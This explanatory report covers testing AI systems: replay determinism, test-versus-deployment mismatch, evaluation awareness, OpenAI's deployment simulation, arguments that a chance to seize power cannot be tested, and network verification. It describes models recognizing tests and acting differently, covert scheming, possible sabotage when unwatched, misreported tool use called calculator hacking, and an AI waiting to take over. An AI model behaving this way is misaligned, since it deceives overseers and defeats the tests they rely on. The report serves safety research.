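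Controlling the batch isn't always enough, even on one machine. Qi and colleagues ran a single request repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 GPU, with nothing else in the batch, and still got different answers. At the 280th token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading candidates. The team traced the problem to a standard attention kernel, and the answers became identical once they disabled it. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the software that schedules requests and stores intermediate results must also be consistent, since a repeatable kernel will give a different result if it receives different data.

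Repeating a model's training is harder still. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, wants developers to make training repeatable so that outsiders can check which code and data produced a published model. LMSYS reports two identical reinforcement learning runs with SGLang, but Hatta notes that developers generally have no guarantee of exact repetition when training moves between a CPU and a GPU. Even with the right hardware, few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model.

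Customers who use a model through a provider's website or programming interface control none of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading models do not accept a temperature setting, so it reports how often a repeated run leads to the same action rather than assuming replay is exact. *Pollard* (2026) treats each new run of a hosted model as a fresh experiment. Customers can still replay recorded answers to test their own code.

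### Services that cannot be rewound

An agent's environment is often harder to reproduce than its model. A tester can restore a mock shop to its state before a purchase, but can't do the same for a real supplier who has received an order or a customer who has read an email. Recorded responses avoid this problem only while the agent makes the same requests. If a repaired agent looks up a different customer, the recording contains no response for that request. The tester then has to stop the replay, write a response by hand, or let the agent query the live service, whose data may have changed since the original run.

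Cut-point replay carries a related risk because any tool that runs live has real effects. Testing a repaired file-deletion tool could delete a real file if the repair is faulty. Chawla and Koul recommend connecting such tools to a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. Someone has to build that copy and keep it similar to the real service.

Recordings can also contain passwords and personal data from real users. Chronicle removes sensitive values before saving anything. If a failure depended on one of those values, such as an unusual character in a customer's name, the replay may not reproduce it.

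### One answer out of many

Exact repetition can make a system look more reliable than it is. If a tester runs the same prompt 1,000 times on a repeatable system, all 1,000 answers will be the same, so they count as one trial under the rule of three. Users of the ordinary service will get a range of answers, because they phrase requests differently and the provider usually leaves sampling on.

Suppose an agent handles a refund correctly with 99 out of 100 random seeds and pays the wrong person with the remaining one. A tester who uses one fixed seed has a 99% chance of choosing one that works, and every repetition will then give the same correct result. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to try many seeds and many versions of the request. Recording each run lets the developer replay any failure.

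## Do tests still hold when the system moves from testing to real use?

A test result applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. Sharing code and equipment between the two removes many differences, but a language model may still distinguish a test from real use by its contents and behave differently. OpenAI has reduced this problem by testing new models on real conversations. The company's largest forecasting errors came mostly from differences between its test software and the live service.

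### Why operating modes should share machinery

An operating mode is a condition in which a system runs, such as testing, supervised use or unsupervised use. The more components two modes share, the more testers can learn about one from a test in the other. Suppose a shopping assistant asks for approval before each purchase in supervised mode and buys without asking in unsupervised mode. If nothing else differs, testers who see no wrong proposals in 3,000 supervised runs can conclude by the rule of three, with about 95% confidence, that the assistant would make a wrong purchase less than once in 1,000 unsupervised runs. If the company uses a smaller model in unsupervised mode to save money, the 3,000 runs provide no evidence about how often that model chooses wrongly.

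Chip designers build a scan chain from the same flip-flops that store data in normal operation, so the test checks parts the customer will use.

### Volkswagen's two engine modes

Some Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level.

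Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the violation notice, which says the software used signals including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure to detect a test. These closely matched the conditions of the official test procedure. A fixed procedure makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognize. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but for a mode that drivers never used on the road.

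### When training and serving use different code

Modes can also differ by accident. Developers often train a model with one program and serve it to users with another, because training has to process large amounts of stored data and serving has to answer quickly. Engineers call the resulting mismatch training-serving skew.

Suppose a model learns to predict delivery times from distances measured along roads, but the live program gives it straight-line distances. The model will predict times that are too short, even though it did well in every test on stored data. The developers can prevent this by using the same code to calculate distances for training and live use. If the live service needs a faster version, they can run 10,000 past orders through both versions and compare the results. Even with identical inputs, a language model's answers can change if the test and live programs round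 numbers differently.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Sometimes the model people test differs from the one they can use. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with downloadable parameters. On LMArena, a public leaderboard, people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reports that an experimental chat version of Maverick, different from the released model, scored 1417 and ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison first reported the ranking without this distinction, then added a correction.

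LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers and used more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to voters. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was changing its leaderboard policies to prevent similar confusion. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later acknowledged that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

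*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the month before the release. LMArena did not require companies to publish the results of such tests. Publishing only the best result can inflate a score even if the company releases the variant that earned it. If 27 variants are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

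### NASA's "test as you fly" rule

NASA's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) tell engineers to "test as you fly", meaning to test a spacecraft in conditions as close to flight as possible. The rule covers hardware, software, operations and environment, because a test that differs from flight in any of these can hide design problems.

Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, give an example of what such tests have caught. Before launching the US laboratory module of the International Space Station, engineers powered up the whole module on the ground and ran typical daily work on it. The main computers crashed. The software laboratory had simulated the module's data traffic inaccurately, and the engineers corrected the software before launch.

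Before its 2019 crew capsule flight, Boeing tested the mission in pieces rather than simulating the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking in one run. The capsule failed to dock with the space station.

Changes made after a test can also invalidate it. Before one space shuttle flight, technicians used pins to plug two damaged oxygen tubes in an engine, and the shuttle launched without another test firing of that engine. A pin came out in flight and damaged the engine's nozzle. In earlier ground tests, 19 pins had come out, 18 of them at the first firing, so another test firing might well have exposed the weak repair.

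NASA acknowledges that nobody can fully reproduce space on Earth, so engineers have to identify each difference between the test and the flight, assess its risk and discuss it with specialists from every engineering division. Gill and colleagues recommend keeping all the differences in one database and starting early, while there is still time to change the tests. The 1986 Challenger accident is NASA's best-known failure to test in realistic conditions. The coldest previous shuttle launch had been at 53°F (12°C), but that morning the two booster rockets were at 25°F and 8°F (−4°C and −13°C). The launch went ahead despite some people's concerns about the cold.

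Realistic testing is expensive, and finished flight hardware may be available for only a few months before launch. Some conditions also take too long to reproduce. The bearings that turn the space station's solar panels had to last 30 years, but the designers had neither the time nor the money for a 30-year test, and no accepted way to speed one up. In 2007 the bearings became so hard to turn that operators had to shut them down.

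### When a model can recognize a test

A language model can behave differently in tests without a separate test mode like Volkswagen's, which was code that an inspector could in principle find. The same parameters process every prompt, but the answer depends on the prompt, and test prompts often look different from real ones. Developers can therefore use the same software and servers for testing and real use and still get misleading results. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

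*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 transcripts of conversations and agent runs, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the aim was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

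They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. Suppose two evaluation transcripts score 1.0 and 0.6, and two real ones score 0.8 and 0.2. The evaluation transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every evaluation transcript scores higher than every real one.

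| Models | AUROC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, three models | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI, three models | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google, two models | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four models with downloadable parameters | 0.78–0.81 (not in order of release) |

The newest model in each company's family did best. Asking a model about evaluations may lead it to rate every transcript as more likely to be an evaluation. AUROC is a good measure here because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if they all rise equally.

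The exact figures depend on the choice of transcripts. The examples of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts, and every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The benchmark also relies on models answering the questions honestly. It measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, but not whether the model would wonder about this unprompted or change its behaviour as a result.

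### Does recognition change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments with tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned openly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase covert actions. Those tests could therefore make a model look safer than it is. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between testing and real use. It also cites a finding that models' statements about being tested have little connection with how they behave.

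Developers often check a model's reasoning for statements that it is being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied a simple formula to the internal values of six models. At the best layer of each model, the formula separated test prompts from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The prompts also differed in subject and style, so the formula may have detected some of those differences instead of awareness of a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions testing in safety evaluations and in real use, but warns that a model that never mentions testing may still be aware of it.

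A model may suspect it is being tested because the environment is unrealistic or because the task is unusual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated these two causes at the UK's AI Security Institute. They copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and had another model play the user and supply the tools' responses. When the simulation used ordinary tasks based on their own staff's work, models could barely distinguish it from real use. The best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

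The researchers then used the same simulation for tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. To the models, these tasks resembled tests noticeably more than real work did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of scenarios without reasoning and 36.3% with it. None of the four models sabotaged the research, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when confident that nobody would catch it.

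They also point out that a suspicious-looking task is less of a problem if it also occurs in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there and its test behaviour would still be representative.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI applies this idea by testing a new model on conversations that people had with an older one. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

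1. The developers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Another model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the developers use the resulting rates as their forecast.
5. After the release, the developers run the same checks on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

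Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied the method to four GPT-5-series releases. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The table gives four examples for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

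| Category | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Simulated rate per 100,000 replies | Failures on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | Fell from 24.9 to 15.9 | Fell from 26.2 to 15.9 | Rose from 2.1% to 2.9% |
| Hate | Rose from 17.8 to 39.0 | Rose from 14.3 to 25.1 | Rose from 2.1% to 5.7% |
| Extremism | Rose from 0.8 to 4.6 | Rose from 0.8 to 1.3 | Stayed at 0% |
| Sexual content | Rose from 88.7 to 110.2 | Fell from 100.3 to 92.1 | Rose from 3.9% to 6.7% |

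Across three such changes of model, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

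The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Developers cannot use this difference to choose between the forecasts, because they don't know before release which rates will change. However, the simulation can sometimes predict a new problem, which a forecast of no change can never do.

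The automated search would also have caught a new kind of misbehaviour before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. This is limited evidence that the method would catch other new kinds of misalignment, because the researchers ran the search after the fact and knew of no other new kind in these releases.

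Real conversations also contained far fewer clues suggesting a test than traditional tests did. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It gave the same label to at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests, often because of signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Suppose a model did something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations it classified as real, and never in those it classified as tests. At GPT-5.2's rates, the harm would occur about 95 times in 100,000 real conversations and about as often in the simulation, but at most about once in 100,000 traditional tests.

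### Where the forecasts went wrong

Half of the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

An error like this could come from the conversations or from the software. People may use the new model differently from the old one, or the test software may not behave like the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again on its own real conversations after release. Any difference between this second simulation and the real rate had to come from the software, because the model and the source of the conversations were the same. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

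forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the mismatch between the test environment and the live service. If older conversations raised a rate by half and the test environment cut it in half, the forecast would be 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of the real rate. The two errors would partly cancel, making the simulation look more accurate than it is.

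The mismatch between environments caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect match, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this, but the published forecasts came from the earlier software.

Like any sampling method, the simulation can't measure very rare failures, and OpenAI puts its limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

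### What realism costs

To keep testing and real use the same, a company has to remove any special fast path from its live service or test that path too. If it switches to a compressed model at busy times but tests only the full model, the tests don't cover what many users get. The company can drop the compressed model and pay for more servers, or test both models and double the testing work. Forecasting failure rates doesn't require bit-for-bit identical outputs, so the company can avoid both the extra servers and the extra testing as long as the two models fail equally often.

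For agents, the main difficulty is simulating tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read files, change them or contact other services, and an unreleased model could do damage if those calls reached live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents.

To produce realistic responses, the simulator used a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original conversation, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and had to identify the real one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulation for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all of them, it did so in 49.5% of cases, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still find differences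 that GPT-5.4 missed.

OpenAI says its developers only have to build the software infrastructure once, and can then reuse conversations and checks. Each new kind of tool still needs its own copy of the surrounding data. The AI Security Institute had to intercept Claude Code's messages to learn how to imitate that one product.

Deployment simulation also requires access to users' private conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details and uses only chats from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not apply to those uses. Outside researchers have no access to the conversations, so they cannot use them to check OpenAI's results.

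WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute for recent private data. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, as for other categories. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools.

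### Can any test reproduce a chance to seize power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that tests will always leave out the most important situation. Their essay *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and the period after, when it could do so if it chose. A failed test is survivable only in the first period, so all safe testing has to happen then. But an AI in that period has no real chance to take over, so developers have to rely on a safety method that nobody has tested on an AI that does.

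They compare this to choosing a dictator. A country could try out a candidate named Bob by making him the mock dictator of a town. Good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him. His powers there are also only pretend, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament.

Testers could try to convince an AI that it has a real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. Testers could instead study the AI's internal states and predict how it would react to a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes far more capable, and nobody could test the theory beforehand. Newton's mechanics gave excellent predictions for centuries,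 but its predictions would be wrong for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

Using the same model, software and permissions in testing and in use answers only part of this argument. It removes accidental differences, such as the one behind OpenAI's largest errors, but it can't give the AI the same opportunity to seize power in both. A real opportunity would make the test dangerous, and a sufficiently capable AI may recognize a fake one. Replaying past conversations doesn't help, because none of them contains a real opportunity.

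Developers could go further by mixing convincing fake opportunities to misbehave into the AI's everyday work. If 99 of every 100 apparent opportunities were fake and the AI could not tell which, it would have a 99% chance of exposing itself whenever it acted on one. This would not deter an AI that could tell the difference, and newer models were better at recognizing tests in EvalDetectBench.

Another approach is to test the controls around the AI instead of its motives. Muruaga did this by inserting attackers' tool calls into runs, so the result does not depend on what the model believes about its situation. Strong controls could delay the second period by preventing a more capable AI from taking over, but that period begins once an AI can get around them.

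The argument is weaker if AI systems gain power gradually. Some systems might then try to seize more power than they should and fail, and developers could learn from these real attempts while recovery was still possible. Yudkowsky and Soares would still count this as evidence from the period when developers can recover, which applies to the later period only if more capable systems behave similarly. A capable AI might also wait to act until it was likely to succeed.

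Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt in conditions they could not test, as with some space probes. Those engineers could calculate the effects of the untested conditions from reliable physical theories. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave in a new situation. Even for ordinary conversations with a model much like its predecessor, OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

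## Can a neural network be built so that its behaviour can be proved or read?

Developers can build neural networks whose behaviour can be proved or read, but so far only when the network is small or the question is narrow. Image classifiers trained so that software could prove some of their answers stable lost 0.2 to 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, depending on the task. Language models whose inner workings people can trace need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. A model's written reasoning is much easier to obtain, but it may not show how the model reached its answer.

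### Proving a limit for every input in a range

A test runs a network on one input, while a verifier is a program that calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a chosen region. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the network layer by layer.

Suppose that a tiny network takes a sensor reading x between 0 and 2, and its output must never exceed 1.5. It has two artificial neurons, a and b:

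a = max(0, x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − x)

output = a + b

Each neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When x lies between 0 and 2, x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of b. Adding these ranges gives an output range of 0 to 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5.

No reading produces an output of 2. Neuron a is above zero only when x is more than 1, and b only when x is less than 1, so they can't both reach their maximum at the same time. The interval method misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent. The verifier can account for it by splitting the range in two.

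| Range of x | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The output is at most 1 in each half, so the network meets its requirement for every reading from 0 to 2. If the requirement had been an output of at most 0.9, the verifier could have returned a counterexample, such as x = 0, which gives an output of 1. A verifier may also run out of time and return no answer.

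Splitting works here because it makes both neurons stable. A stable neuron either always outputs zero or always passes its value on unchanged within the region, so the verifier can replace it with a linear formula. An unstable neuron leaves two cases to consider, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of cases. Finding the exact limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. The best verifiers therefore use limits that preserve some of the connections between neurons, and split the region only where those limits are too loose.

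### The collision-avoidance networks

The ACAS Xu system advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace its large table of precalculated advice. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the situation, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system picks the one with the lowest score.

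These networks became a standard problem for verifiers after Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for them in 2017. One property requires that the network not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers every combination of distance, direction and speed in the stated region. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

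The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific flight situation that an engineer can examine and that random testing might never have produced.

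### How large a network can a verifier handle?

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and the properties to be verified have become larger and more complex each year since the competition began in 2020. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports successes on networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. It notes that most of this work concerned one kind of property, that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer.

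The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. Each property concerned small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to the whole image. In 2025 the National Academies had judged perception networks too large for such proofs. But these 18 properties cover very little of what a perception system has to do.

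How much can be proved about a network depends on its type as much as its size. Language models are transformers, which use several operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition included two transformer image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties for them, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. The tool's developers had set these problems and left out the ones that were easy to prove.

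Another tool, ACT, returned a proof for all 200. Ladner and colleagues report that the judges marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, which is some reason to be cautious about that score. The transformer problems were also unlikely to expose a false proof, because the people who set them had removed the cases where an attack could find a counterexample.

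In the competition's language problems, the tools verify a small classifier and leave out the language model. An existing model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons sorts the result. One classifier recognizes when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box in the 30-dimensional space that contains several paraphrases of one question. The best tools proved correctness for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence would produce.

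### Checking the verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen tools had answers marked as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

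Many verifiers analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but real computers round numbers, and different software may round them differently. If an output is very close to its limit, the network on the aircraft could cross that limit even though the mathematical version does not. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to produce a written proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

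Building a verifier has become easier. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months, using the AI coding assistant Claude Code to write the program. Vibecheck came second overall in competition, and the judges found no incorrect answers.

### Training a network to be provable

Two networks can behave identically but differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make stable neurons unstable without changing its outputs. For example, it could replace a stable neuron that calculates x + 1 with a − b + 2, where a and b are the outputs of the two unstable neurons from the sensor example. The result is the same for every x, but the verifier has more cases to consider.

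Developers can train a network to be easier to verify by rewarding stable neurons, which leaves fewer cases to split, and by penalizing large weights so that many shrink to zero. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs, each uncertain by 0.1 in either direction. If every weight is 1, the sum is uncertain by 10. If only five of those weights remain, it is uncertain by 0.5, so the limits passed to the next layer are much tighter.

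Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and interval bounds put the network's score for "cat" between 2.0 and 3.0 and its score for "dog" between 1.0 and 2.5. "Dog" could then score as much as 0.5 higher than "cat", so the verifier cannot rule out a mistake. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the lower bound for "cat" above the upper bound for "dog".

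Using only this goal makes the network too cautious, so recent methods combine it with adversarial training. They minimize

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss

where the attack loss measures errors on altered images that an attack program has found, and α sets the balance. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on one set of photographs. Ordinary accuracy rose as α fell. The share of provable answers also rose at first, but then dropped sharply.

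### What provability costs in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change would alter the label. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The permitted change is usually 2/255, meaning each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by up to 2. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so one proof covers up to 5<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>2147</sup>, versions of it.

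Melis and colleagues compared certified networks with networks of the same design that had only adversarial training.

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy without certified training | Ordinary accuracy with it | Certified accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% of the brightness range | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
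| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The relative loss in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.11 for the smaller permitted change and 0.27 for the larger one. On handwritten digits, it is almost zero. These figures probably understate the loss compared with an ordinary network, because adversarial training itself tends to reduce accuracy. The best unrestricted networks label over 99% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but they are much larger and are trained on many more images, so certification does not account for the whole difference.

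The networks without certified training had a certified accuracy of about zero. The verifier could not prove anything about the first ten images in each set, even with 1,000 seconds per image. A network can still resist attacks when the verifier cannot prove that it will. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, a strong set of attacks failed on 72.4% of photographs for the network without certified training and on 68.4% for the certified one. Certified training made the network slightly easier to attack in tests, but it let the verifier prove that no attack of the permitted size would succeed on 65.1% of the photographs.

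Better training methods have reduced the loss. For the smaller change, training with the interval goal alone gave 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, while Ladner and colleagues report newer networks that reach 83.5% and 66.0%. For the larger change, certified accuracy rose only from 35.3% with the interval goal alone to 35.8% with Melis and colleagues' method. One design with a different kind of neuron reached 40.4%.

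The published figures may be too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same photographs they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the settings on separate photographs, the results were always worse. They also found that older methods do much better with careful tuning, and that progress has stalled when larger changes to the photographs are permitted.

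Verification itself takes a lot of computing. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying one method's best CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best. Larger networks can also be harder to certify. In Ladner and colleagues' figures for the smaller change, a wider version of the same design had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier ran out of time on 14% of photographs for the wider network, compared with 7% for the narrower one.

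In theory, the loss may be avoidable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a proof that networks suited to interval bounds can approximate the same functions as ordinary networks. However, the network in that proof probably grows exponentially with the size of the input region, which would make it too large to build for a realistic task.

### Networks with most connections removed

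Some researchers prove properties of a network by bounding the values its internal calculation can produce. Others want to understand the calculation itself, so that a tester can see which rule the network follows. This is difficult in an ordinary, or dense, model because nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

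To measure how readable a model was, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still achieve a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The program switched off the neurons outside the circuit by fixing each one at its average value.

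The readability score is the geometric mean of the number of connections in these circuits, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the score. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections have a geometric mean of 100. When the sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of the dense model's. Switching off a circuit alone severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the model used the circuit.

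The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the model, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose a simple list has one opening bracket in ten tokens, an average of 0.1, and a nested list has two in ten, an average of 0.2. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket instead of two.

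Gao and colleagues tested this and found that the full model did fail on long lists. They could also make it add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the test they got from reading the circuit worked even on models they could not read.

### What readable weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model sparser at the same total size improves its readability but reduces its capability. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, and hope instead to build readable models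 as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Reading a circuit also takes labour. The team spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. More complicated behaviour would produce much larger circuits, and the team accepts that some of what capable models do may have no simple description.

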